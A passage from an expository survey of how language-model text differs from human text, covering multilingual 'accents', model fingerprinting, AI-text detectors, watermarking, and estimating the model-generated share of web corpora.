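Models also differ in the phrases they use often. Among the 2024 models that Sun and colleagues compared, GPT-4o often opened with "certainly", whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to refer back to the request with "according to the text" or "based on the text". Lists of such phrases go out of date with each release.

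### The English accent of multilingual models

Interference needs a second language, and for most models that language is English. Guo and colleagues selected 3,722 topics that have Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese and French, and asked six models to describe each topic in each language. To compare vocabularies, they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' words and those of the articles. To compare grammar, they drew each sentence as a tree showing which word depends on which, scored the similarity of two sentences by their matching subtrees, and calculated

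divergence = S(human, human) + S(model, model) − 2 · S(human, model)

where S is the average similarity between sentences from the two groups named. If the models' sentences had the same mix of structures as the human ones, the three averages would be equal and the result would be zero.

The vocabulary results match the idea of an accent. Two samples of human text differ a little, and that difference serves as the baseline. Llama 3.1 8B exceeded the baseline by 3.7 points in English, 7.4 in Chinese and 7.3 in French. The grammar results do not fit this pattern. The same model exceeded the baseline by 13.3 points in English, 7.4 in Chinese and 8.0 in French. Its grammar was least natural in English by this measure, so an unnatural score alone does not show that a model has an accent.

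Specific constructions are better evidence. Two adjectives joined by a conjunction, as in "blue and white", appeared 37 times per 40,000 three-word sequences in human English, 4 times in human Chinese, which often omits the conjunction, and 22 times in Llama's Chinese. A pattern typical of the English passive, as in "he was named", appeared 175 times in human English, 10 times in human Chinese and 56 times in Llama's Chinese. These counts show that Llama's Chinese leans toward English, but they don't measure how strong the accent is overall, because the researchers chose the patterns as illustrations. Annotators found it hard to judge naturalness from single texts, as Tirkkonen-Condit's readers had with translations.

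Qwen2, from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote less natural Chinese than the American Llama 3.1 on both of the study's measures. Guo and colleagues suspect that this is because Qwen's developers used synthetic data in pretraining and Llama's avoided it. They could not check, since neither developer discloses the exact composition of its training data.

Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested whether text generated by multilingual models resembles translations from English. They trained classifiers only on human text, half of it original speeches from the European Parliament and half human translations from English. The classifiers labeled new human texts with more than 99% accuracy in German, Spanish and Greek. The researchers then gave two models the opening sentence of a speech and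 had them continue it directly in the target language. The German classifier labeled 60.2% of the texts from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 37.6% of those from Llama 3.3 70B as translations. In Spanish, the shares were 56.6% and 34.7%.

These texts were not translations, but a classifier with only two labels has to assign one of them even to an unfamiliar kind of text. The researchers therefore ran the same test in English, where the texts could not be translations from English. The classifier flagged some of the models' English texts too, so part of the effect does not come from English influence. But in a second experiment, which limited the human data to confirmed native speakers, the classifier flagged little or none of the models' English, while the share flagged in German was 18 to 26 percentage points higher.

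One possible explanation is that models process other languages through English internally, as some studies of their internal representations suggest. Another is that they reproduce the translated text in their training data. The classifiers flagged less of the models' Greek and Pashto than of their German and Spanish, and Valentini and colleagues suggest that the training data for Greek and Pashto contains fewer translations. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with evidence that machine translations make up much of the web in languages with few resources. The Pashto classifier was also only 87.5% accurate. Testing models whose training data is public could help distinguish between the two explanations.

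### Literal habits from fine-tuning data

The evidence that training data is at fault is firmer for translation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*Lost in Literalism*, 2025) had three expert translators mark unnaturally literal passages in translations by language models. One model wrote "gain more quality of life" where the natural English is "improve the quality of life". Such passages took up more than a fifth of the text in 45.0% of the English-to-Chinese documents and 51.1% of the German-to-English ones.

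Telling a model to write naturally did not reliably help, but asking GPT-4 to polish its own translations cut the share of documents with unnatural phrasing from 43% to 25%. The model could therefore produce more natural phrasing but often didn't when asked to translate. The translators also examined a sample of the pairs that developers use to fine-tune models for translation, and found unnatural phrasing in 40.4% of the English–Chinese pairs and 34.2% of the German–English ones. When the researchers polished the human reference translations, or filtered out the unnatural ones, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the resulting data, both models translated more naturally. Because the researchers changed the data and the output changed with it, this is stronger evidence than a correlation that training data contributes to unnatural translation.

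Models can favour literal translations even when they are not shown the source text. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) contains 600 lines of English subtitles, each with an awkward Swedish version from a translation program and a more idiomatic human one. In "You're a detective", for example, the program kept the article "a", which Swedish omits before an occupation. When the researchers tested various smaller models, the models often gave the awkward version the higher probability. They did this more when the prompt included the English line, but still did it often without that line, so the preference must partly come from training.

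### Telling one model's text from another's

Koppel and Ordan's second classifier identified the language a text had been translated from. A classifier can identify the model behind a text in much the same way. Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 responses from each of five chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and trained a classifier on 10,000 of each. It named the right chatbot for 97.1% of the remaining responses, where guessing would get 20%. They then altered the responses in various ways and trained a new classifier each time:

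| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Responses translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Responses paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Much of the fingerprint is in the choice of words, since scrambling their order lowers a classifier's accuracy only slightly. But a classifier can still tell the models apart when their responses are translated into Chinese, which removes all the original words, so the models must also differ in what they say and how they arrange it. A classifier trained only on ordinary responses might do worse on paraphrases unless it is retrained on them.

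In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models under harsher conditions, with only 799 prompts. A logistic regression that combined several kinds of features correctly identified which model wrote a response 81.4% of the time. It was still right 55.9% of the time after another model had paraphrased every response and the researchers had removed formatting, capitals, punctuation and the words at the start and end of each one. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

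The kind of task affected accuracy more than paraphrasing did. On a separate set of prompts, with 40 for each kind of task, the classifier's accuracy was 95.3% for arguments and advice and 87.8% for creative writing, but 39.4% when the models had to combine given sources and 35.9% when they had to rewrite a given text. Much of the synthetic data deliberately made for pretraining consists of rewritten web pages, so identifying which model rewrote a page may be much harder than the headline accuracies suggest.

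Closely related models are also harder to separate. Accuracy in distinguishing between two Llama models was 61% to 72%, compared with 50% by chance. The classifier could still tell a distilled student from its teacher, with 74.6% accuracy for a Llama pair, 77.9% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair.

A model fine-tuned on another model's responses can pick up much of that model's style. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on responses from Llama and another on responses from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. When they instead fine-tuned Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in telling those two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%.

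### Fingerprints from identical training data

The remaining 59.8% raises the question of why two models trained on the same text should differ at all. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, removed one difference after another. They began with six public models of similar size from different developers, which a classifier told apart with 85.0% accuracy (16.7% for guessing). Then they trained their own models on an identical set of 100 billion tokens and classified them three at a time, so that guessing would give 33.3%:

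- three models of different sizes: 55.6%
- three of the same size, trained with different learning rates (how far each training step adjusts the model): 49.4%
- three that differed only in the random seed: 46.1%

The seed sets the model's starting values and the order in which it sees the data. Changing just one of these also left a detectable difference, which was weaker when only the starting values changed. The differences faded when training was extended to a trillion tokens. Fine-tuning copies of one model on the same examples in different orders was enough to create new differences, and the copies could be told apart with 40.3% accuracy.

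These accuracies are low, and the researchers needed up to a million texts from each model to reach them. Most of a fingerprint seems to come from the data, and a small part from chance differences in training. A faint difference between two models therefore does not prove that they were trained on different text.

### Where the comparison with translation breaks down

Researchers can compare the wording of translations because the source text fixes the content. A chatbot answering an open question also chooses the content, so its answer may differ from a person's in vocabulary or in the points it raises. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, summaries that kept little except the content were still enough to identify the chatbot more than half the time.

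Without a source text, the cause of interference is also harder to identify. Koppel and Ordan knew which language each text was translated from, so they could train a classifier on translations from French and test it on translations from Finnish. In a freely generated text, an odd phrase could come from the prompt, from English, from translated pages in the pretraining data, or from an earlier model's output. Researchers can isolate the influence of an earlier model when they choose the teacher model themselves, as Sun and colleagues did, but not in a text from the web. Modarres and colleagues found the traces of particular models to be weakest in rewritten pages, which are also where the analogy with translation fits best.

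Model-generated text also differs from human translations because of preference training, in which developers do something like revising a chatbot's writing to remove what readers find odd. Nobody does this systematically to translations. Valentini and colleagues found signs of it in their German texts. The word "äußerst" ("extremely") marks a text as translated, and the models largely avoided it. Frequent use of the very common word "auch" ("also") is the strongest sign that a text was originally written in German, and the models' use of it was closer to that of translators than of native speakers. A reader may stumble over one strange "äußerst", but hardly anyone notices that a text has too few uses of "auch". The native speaker who checked a small sample of German sentences flagged none of Gemini's, although the classifier had flagged 60.2% of Gemini's longer texts. The researchers think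 preference training is the likely reason, but they did not compare models before and after it.

Later training may make models easier to tell apart even if it removes oddities. Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished four pretrained models with 87.3% accuracy and their finished versions with 96.3%. Using formatting alone, the classifier was 38.5% accurate on the pretrained models and 77.7% on the finished ones, compared with 25% for guessing. The pretrained models continued web pages while the finished ones answered questions, so the tasks explain some of the difference. Still, headings, bullet points and bold type are largely characteristic of finished chatbots and have no counterpart in translationese.

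Developers can also use preference training to target the less visible features. Guo and colleagues took answers that people had written in Chinese, had a model translate them into English and back, and trained Llama 3.1 to prefer the human version. In question answering, Llama's grammatical divergence from human text fell from 12.2 to 9.4, while its vocabulary divergence stayed at 28.0.

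## Deciding whether a single document is model-generated

The differences described so far are mostly averages over thousands of texts, but someone cleaning a corpus has to judge one page at a time, often a short one, without knowing which model might have written it. A detector gives the page a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Some detectors measure how predictable the text is to a language model, some are trained on labeled examples, and some look for a watermark, a hidden pattern that a model's developer adds to its output.

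### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

Sensitivity is the share of model-generated texts that a detector flags. Specificity is the share of human texts that it does not flag, so a detector with 99% specificity has a false-positive rate of 1%. Moving the threshold raises one and lowers the other, so a sensitivity figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

Neither number is the chance that a flagged page is really model-generated. That also depends on the prevalence π, the true share of model-generated pages in the corpus:

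P(model-generated | flagged) = sensitivity · π / [sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π)]

Take 100,000 pages and a detector with 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Prevalence | Model-generated pages flagged | Human pages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 of 10,000 | 900 of 90,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 900 of 1,000 | 990 of 99,000 | 48% |

At a prevalence of 1%, more than half of the flagged pages are human, even though the detector's error rates have not changed. If its false-positive rate were 0.01%, it would flag only about 10 in every 100,000 human pages, and 99% of its flags would be correct. For a corpus that is mostly human, a very low false-positive rate matters more than a few extra percentage points of sensitivity.

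Small tests can't establish very low false-positive rates. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports that two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 model-generated ones. But a detector with an actual false-positive rate of 1% would make no errors on 200 human texts about 13% of the time.

### Detectors that measure predictability

The simplest detector flags any text to which a language model assigns a high probability. It fails because probability depends heavily on the subject. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a paragraph GPT-4 wrote about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. A model that has not seen the prompt gives this odd combination a low probability, so the paragraph looks human-written. Better methods compare a text's probability with a baseline for that text.

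DetectGPT, which Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced, uses slightly altered copies of the text as the baseline:

1. A helper model blanks out random two-word stretches, about 15% of the words in total, and fills the gaps with words of its own. It does this 100 times.
2. The model suspected of writing the text computes the log-probability of the original, log p(x), and of each altered copy, log p(x̃).
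3. The detector subtracts the average for the copies from the value for the original:

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

It then divides d(x) by the standard deviation of the copies' values and compares the result with a threshold. The reasoning is that a model's own text is near a local peak of the model's probability function, so almost any change makes it less probable, whereas changing a person's text may raise or lower its probability. The method is known as probability curvature because d(x) approximates the curvature of the log-probability around the text.

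Mitchell and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a random model-generated text gets a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5. Over five models, DetectGPT averaged 0.97 on news and stories and 0.92 on Wikipedia passages, but only 0.79 on Wikipedia passages generated by the largest model. It needs about 100 model runs per text, and it needs the suspected model's probabilities, which ChatGPT did not provide. A detector can use another model's probabilities instead, but when Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, tried this on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, DetectGPT's AUROC was only 0.72.

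Their own method, Fast-DetectGPT, leaves the text unchanged. At each position it compares the actual token with the other tokens that a model might have put there. A single run of the model supplies all the probabilities:

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability that randomly drawn tokens would have in the same positions. Suppose the model gives three candidates for one position probabilities of 60, 30 and 10%. A token drawn with those probabilities has an average log-probability of −0.90. The most likely candidate has a log-probability of −0.51, which raises the score, and the second has −1.20, which lowers it. In the experiments, human texts scored around 0 and generated ones around 3. AUROC on ChatGPT and GPT-4 text rose to 0.93, and the running time fell from DetectGPT's 22 hours to four minutes.

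The method could not distinguish human text from text drawn in exactly the proportions 60, 30 and 10, because both would score zero on average. It therefore depends on generated text favouring probable tokens more than the scoring model's probabilities would suggest, as happens at a temperature below 1.

Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, runs two closely related models over the text and takes a ratio:

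B(x) = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

Log-perplexity is the average of −log p over the tokens, or how surprising the text is to the first model. Log-cross-perplexity measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other, averaged over the same positions:

−(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ p₁(v at position i) · log p₂(v at position i)

L is the number of tokens, and v runs over the vocabulary. A strange subject raises both quantities, so its effect largely cancels out. Human text scores about 1 on average, and Binoculars flags anything below 0.901. The capybara paragraph scored 0.73. In tests on news, stories and student essays, Binoculars caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

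Binoculars also flagged 3 of 11 famous human texts, including the US Constitution. These texts appear so often in training data that models can predict every word. Such errors may not matter to a teacher checking essays, but a developer who used Binoculars to filter a training set would remove the Constitution from it. In languages where the two scoring models were weak, such as Urdu and Bulgarian, the detector rarely flagged human text but missed much of the machine text.

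These methods work less well than they used to. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT on scientific abstracts rewritten by 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. With thresholds set to flag 1% of human abstracts, both methods missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every version. Results also vary with the test collection. *DWT-Fusion* (Özdaş and Osmanoğlu, 2026) presents a newer training-free method that reached an AUROC of 0.99 on one public benchmark and 0.75 on another.

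Averaging over every token, including stock phrases that people and models share, may partly explain why these scores are weak. In *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately examined the 15% of tokens in each text that a scoring model found least likely. In that group, the tokens in generated text were 9.7 times as probable as those in human text, compared with 1.4 times among high-probability tokens. Most of the evidence is therefore in the least likely tokens, where models choose more predictable words than people do.

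### Trained classifiers and prompted models

A trained classifier learns from labeled examples, as the translationese classifiers did, but it usually starts from a language model instead of a list of function words. It can be almost perfect on text similar to its training data. Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*, reached 99.6% accuracy on individual tokens, but the test texts came from the same 21 models and 10 collections as the training texts. Such a test doesn't measure how well the classifier would do on a new model or genre.

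The developers of Pangram try to prevent their classifier from learning the topic. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), they pair human texts with closely matched model-generated ones and look for difficult examples to add to the training data. Pangram divides a long document into windows, classifies each one and reports the fraction that looks model-generated. The company has also released an open model, EditLens, which is less accurate. Across 19 evaluations of fully model-written documents in *IdeaLens* (2026), Pangram 4 detected 97.3% and EditLens detected 81.8%.

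General-purpose chatbots have recently caught up with specialized detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave each model one document at a time and a fixed prompt, without examples or web access. The prompt asked for the main clues, with quotations, and then for the share of the prose written by AI. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, labeled the prose correctly 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 94%. On 36,427 documents from 24 public benchmarks, Gemini 4 Carbon and the specialized detector Pangram 4.1 each caught about 97% of the fully model-written texts. Gemini flagged 1 of 9,687 human texts in English, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the results give its detector little advantage over Gemini.

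The benchmarks were public, so some of the texts may have been in the models' training data. Desai and colleagues therefore also tested 200 stories from after the training cutoffs. Accuracy on these was at most 3.4% lower than on the other fiction. Claude Opus 5.5 still sometimes gave the bad reason that a text must be human because it mentioned a date before 2022. When it did so for texts in which a model had written up a person's ideas, its accuracy in judging the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

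### Detecting machine translation

Machine translation is harder to detect, because the source text fixes most of the content and human translators leave a fingerprint too. García-Romero, Esplà-Gomis and Sánchez-Martínez (2026), in *Automatic Machine Translation Detection Using a Surrogate Multilingual Translation Model*, use one translation system as a surrogate for whichever system may have produced the text:

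1. They feed the source sentence into the surrogate, a public model called NLLB.
2. They make the surrogate go through the existing translation token by token, instead of writing its own.
3. At each token they record the surrogate's internal state, a long list of numbers, partway through its calculation.
4. A small classifier, trained on human and machine translations of the same sentences, turns these lists into a probability that the translation is human.

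The method correctly classified 60% to 80% of single sentences, where guessing would give 50%. It did best on German-to-Spanish translations from Google's MADLAD system and worst on English-to-German translations from Tower, a system built on a large language model. Accuracy usually fell by several points on translations from a system the classifier had not been trained on. The researchers also retrained a leading detector of general AI text on the same task, and it scored 49% to 57%, close to chance, so detecting AI text in general is evidently not enough to find machine translations.

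Longer passages would probably help, as they do with translationese. The larger obstacle in judging a web corpus is that the method needs the source sentence, which rarely accompanies a crawled page. Developers of translation systems have it because they collect sentences in pairs.

### Watermarks

Watermarking adds a detectable pattern to text as a model generates it, so detection no longer depends on how the model happens to write. In 2011 Ashish Venugopal and colleagues at Google designed an early version to keep their system's translations, which were spreading across the web, out of the training data for later systems. For each sentence, the system already produced a ranked list of possible translations. A hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but random-looking output, assigned ones and zeros to the word sequences in each candidate. The system then favored good candidates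 with unusually many ones. Ordinary text has about as many ones as zeros, so a clear excess of ones across a collection of text suggested that it came from Google's system.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, made the choice token by token:

1. A hash of the previous token sets the starting point of a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
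3. The software adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token, which multiplies the token's odds against any red token by e^δ.
4. The model draws the next token as usual.

With δ = 2, e^δ is about 7.4, so a green word and a red word that were equally likely now have probabilities of 88% and 12%. The watermark has little effect where only one word fits. If "Obama" has a 99% chance of following "Barack", its chance is still at least 93% when it falls on the red list.

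To check a text, a detector needs the hash function and its secret key, but not the model. It reconstructs the lists, counts the green tokens g among the T tokens of the text, and computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

An unmarked text should have about γT green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. For 130 green tokens in 200, with γ = 0.5, z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2. Unmarked text exceeds a threshold of 4 only about 3 times in 100,000, so this text almost certainly carries the watermark. The same proportion in a shorter text is weaker evidence, since 65 green tokens in 100 gives a z of only 3. At 200 tokens, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of watermarked passages. They mainly missed predictable passages, including some the model had reproduced from memory, because these left the model too few real choices to carry the signal.

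Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text is one of the systems now in use. It chooses each token through a tournament among candidates, in which a secret key and the preceding tokens determine the winner of each round. Anthropic says its models released after August 2, 2026 carry a version of it, though it has not published the settings.

Outsiders have trouble confirming that a model is watermarked. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) introduced tests that don't require the watermark key. The tester repeatedly asks a model to choose one of a few words after different short contexts, and looks for preferences that shift with the context in a way that ordinary language would not explain. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried this on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as watermarked, and found no sign of a watermark in ten attempts. One possible reason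 is that SynthID-Text leaves a token unmarked when its context has occurred before. If Anthropic's version also counts contexts that occur in the prompt, a test that makes the model copy a context from the prompt always measures unmarked text.

Desyatirikov then had the model assemble a new context for itself. The expected shift appeared in Fable but not in two Claude models then listed as unmarked. The result was still inconclusive under the rules set in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some contexts more than others. Anthropic later listed both Claude models as watermarked, and one of them then showed a shift of the same size. This is suggestive, but an open model with no watermark also showed an equally large shift.

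For someone judging a corpus, a watermark is useful only if the developer shares the key or offers a detection service. It covers only the models whose developers use it, and only text generated since they began. Within those limits it is the most dependable evidence available, because the false-positive rate comes from a calculation and does not depend on how a person writes. (The signal can also leave traces in a model trained on watermarked text.)

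### When accuracy drops

A trained detector can fail when a new model is released. Nakajima and Mizuno took 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 and had each of 23 model versions reduce every abstract to key points, then write it out again from those points. They trained their own detectors on the results, setting each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on the version being tested typically caught 99.9% of its rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions still caught at least 85% in 18 of 20 cases, but caught 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. These two versions' vocabulary had also moved furthest from that of their predecessors, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. A corpus builder could therefore measure this divergence on a sample of a new model's text as an early warning that existing detectors may miss it.

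Adding more detectors didn't solve the problem. Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 detectors and counted an abstract as model-generated if at least one flagged it. This caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Pangram has the same weakness. Version 3.3.2 flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that an earlier version classified 66% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as human shortly after the model's release, and that an update in May 2026 greatly improved the result. Pangram has since replaced version 3.3.2, so its figures are out of date, but the delay between a model's release and the detector's update remains.

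The much better figures from Desai and colleagues are for texts that a model wrote entirely, while Nakajima and Mizuno tested rewrites, in which a person supplied the content. In Desai and colleagues' sample of 860 documents, leading chatbots had the same difficulty, recognizing the model's prose in only 77% to 81% of the texts based on human ideas. The lower figures are therefore more relevant to a corpus with many rephrased web pages.

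Detection accuracy also varies by language. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of the non-English model-generated texts in a multilingual benchmark, while its open version caught 36%. False positives seem to be less of a problem. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) found that Pangram flagged almost nothing in American and Chinese government documents from 2021. They add that few independent studies have checked its accuracy in Chinese, and low scores on human documents can't show how much Chinese machine text it would miss.

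Genre affects detection even within science. Pangram missed 45% of the rewritten abstracts in the health sciences but 27% in the social sciences. Short texts are harder for nearly every method. *SnapJudge* (2026) found that length affected Pangram 4 much more than it affected the study's own detectors, which still caught more than 80% of passages under 100 words.

Editing and paraphrasing weaken every kind of detector, including watermark tests. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited model-written abstracts, and Pangram no longer classified 18% to 23% of the edited versions as AI. When a model instead revises a person's text, there is less to detect. *SnapJudge* reports that, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the larger version of EditLens caught 65% of human texts that a model had heavily polished and 13% of those it had lightly polished. Many of the misses on lightly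 polished texts are not really errors, because a text with a few corrected commas is not model-generated in any useful sense. Benchmarks differ in how much model editing makes a text count as model-generated, so their accuracy figures are not always comparable.

Two good detectors can disagree on real documents of unknown origin. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labeled AI and half human. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles. In 108 of the 118 disagreements, Pangram had flagged the article and GPTZero had not, and nobody knows which was right.

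### Human writers whom detectors wrongly flag

Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which commercial detectors flagged 48% to 76% of essays by non-native speakers taking an English test. A likely reason is that learners use a narrower vocabulary, which makes their writing more predictable. But such errors are not inevitable, since Binoculars, a method based on predictability, correctly labeled 99.67% of essays from a website for English learners. It did equally well on grammar-corrected versions of those essays. The two results come from different essays, so they do not contradict each other.

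Recent false-positive rates are far lower, but many of them come from published abstracts, government documents and other professional writing, so they are weak evidence about learners. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) is more relevant because it covers university applicants. Pangram and GPTZero rarely labeled essays from before ChatGPT as "AI". Pangram's false positives rose sharply when the researchers also counted the label "mixed". GPTZero's rose only slightly with that change alone, but about tenfold when the researchers also accepted less confident verdicts. Anyone using these tools as a filter should therefore treat "mixed" as a separate category.

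A student falsely accused of submitting model-generated text can lose a degree. When a filter wrongly deletes a human-written page from a training corpus, the damage is less visible because nobody complains. If the deleted pages come disproportionately from learners or from people who write in a formulaic way, the remaining corpus represents fewer kinds of human writing, and filtering has caused some of the narrowing it was meant to prevent.

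### Comparing the methods

Price limits which detectors a corpus builder can use. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents, averaging about 750 words each, at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1. At those rates, checking a billion such documents would cost $27 million or $376 million. The most accurate detectors are therefore practical only for samples, and filtering a whole web corpus requires a cheaper, usually less accurate detector.

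| Method | Cost | Access needed | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | About 100 model runs per text | Probabilities from the suspected model or a substitute | Misses text from models unlike the substitute |
| Fast-DetectGPT | One or two model runs | Probabilities from the suspected model or a substitute | Misses rewritten text |
| Binoculars | Two model runs | Two related open models | Misses rewritten text and less common languages; flags famous texts |
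| Trained classifier | One run of an open model, or $376 per 1,000 documents for Pangram 4.1 | Labeled examples, or a paid service | Misses text from newly released models |
| Prompted chatbot | $27 per 1,000 documents for GPT-6.1 Sol | A paid service | Misses model prose based on human ideas |
| Surrogate translation model | One run of a translation model and a small classifier | The source sentence and labeled translations | Wrong on 20% to 40% of sentences |
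| Watermark test | Very low | The secret key or the developer's detection service | Misses unmarked, short and predictable text |

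## Estimating how much of a corpus is model-generated

A detector that is too unreliable to judge a single page can still give a good estimate of how much of a corpus is model-generated, if its error rates are known. Those rates are needed to correct the share of pages it flags, which includes human-written pages flagged by mistake and leaves out model-generated pages that the detector missed.

### Correcting the count

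Write F for the share of pages flagged, π for the prevalence, s for the sensitivity and φ for the false-positive rate. The flags come partly from model-generated pages and partly from human ones:

F = s · π + φ · (1 − π)

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (F − φ) / (s − φ)

If a detector with a false-positive rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 75% flags 12% of a corpus, the model-generated share is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05) = 0.07 / 0.70 = 10%. In a corpus of 100,000 pages, 10,000 would then be model-generated. The detector would correctly flag 7,500 of these and wrongly flag 4,500 of the 90,000 human pages, for a total of 12,000 flags, which matches the observed 12%.

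The raw count was only two points off in this example because false positives and false negatives partly cancelled. The same detector would flag 5% of a corpus with no model-generated text and 33% of a corpus that is 40% model-generated. Raw counts from this detector therefore overstate prevalence when it is low, understate it when it is high, and make growth look slower than it is.

The corrected estimate is only as accurate as the error rates used to compute it. If the false-positive rate in the example were 8%, the estimated prevalence would be 6%, and if it were 2%, the estimate would be almost 14%. The sampling error from checking a random 2,000 pages would be only about two percentage points either way. With a sample that large, measuring the detector's errors on the right kind of text is usually more useful than checking more pages.

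### Estimating the share without labeling documents

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, skip the step of classifying documents. They treat a corpus as a mixture, (1 − α)P + αQ, where P is the distribution of human text, Q is the distribution of model-generated text, and α is the share they want to find. They applied this to peer reviews for AI conferences:

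1. They collected reviews from before ChatGPT, then had a model review papers using the instructions that the human reviewers had received.
2. For each adjective t, they calculated the share of human sentences that contain it, p(t), and the share of model-generated sentences that do, q(t).
3. For each sentence x in the new reviews, they calculated P(x) by multiplying p(t) for every adjective in the sentence and 1 − p(t) for every adjective not in it. They calculated Q(x) in the same way from q(t).
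4. They chose the α that makes the new reviews most probable, which is the one that maximizes

L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

A hypothetical example with one adjective shows why this works. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 0.1% of human sentences, 3% of model-generated ones and 0.4% of the new reviews. The best estimate of α is (0.4 − 0.1) / (3 − 0.1), or about 10%. This is the same correction formula, with the word used as a very weak detector that has a sensitivity of 3% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The full method combines hundreds of these detectors without classifying any individual sentence as human or model-generated.

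Liang and colleagues estimated that models had written or substantially changed 10.6% of the sentences in reviews for the large conferences ICLR 2024 and 16.9% for EMNLP 2023. They found no significant sign of this in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) reports that the method's error was below 2.4% on mixtures of known composition. Counting the sentences flagged by existing detectors was much less accurate. Three of the four detectors, including DetectGPT, gave nearly the same estimate whatever the true share was.

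The method suits peer reviews because they are all one kind of text, and the researchers could generate matching examples. A web crawl mixes recipes, court rulings and product pages, and its model-generated text comes from unknown models and prompts, so there is no single P or Q. The estimate of α would also rise over time if people picked up the adjectives that models favour, because human-written sentences would start to look like Q.

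### A corrected estimate for the web

The most thorough estimate for the web comes from Visokay and colleagues. They used Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that scans the public web roughly once a month and supplies much of the text in pretraining corpora. They drew 20,000 domains from each of 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, then random pages within each domain, 5.1 million pages in total. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words. They define a page as AI-generated if a model wrote or revised it.

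EditLens, Pangram's open detector, was run on every page, and a second detector, Binoculars, was run on pages containing English. Binoculars had a sensitivity of only 0.151 on non-English benchmark texts, so it was not worth running on pages without English. EditLens was more sensitive on non-English text, but still only about half as sensitive as on fully model-generated English text.

The 30 crawls from before 2022 served as a control. Almost none of those pages can be model-generated, so nearly every flag on them is a false positive. The researchers had set EditLens to flag 1% of human benchmark texts, but it flagged 4.5% of the English pages in the control crawls and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The mistakes clustered within domains, which suggests that site templates triggered them. The researchers also ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 control pages. It flagged two, neither of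 which was among the 1,593 that EditLens had flagged. Anyone who has older text from the same sources as their corpus can measure false positives this way, and the result will be more relevant than a benchmark figure.

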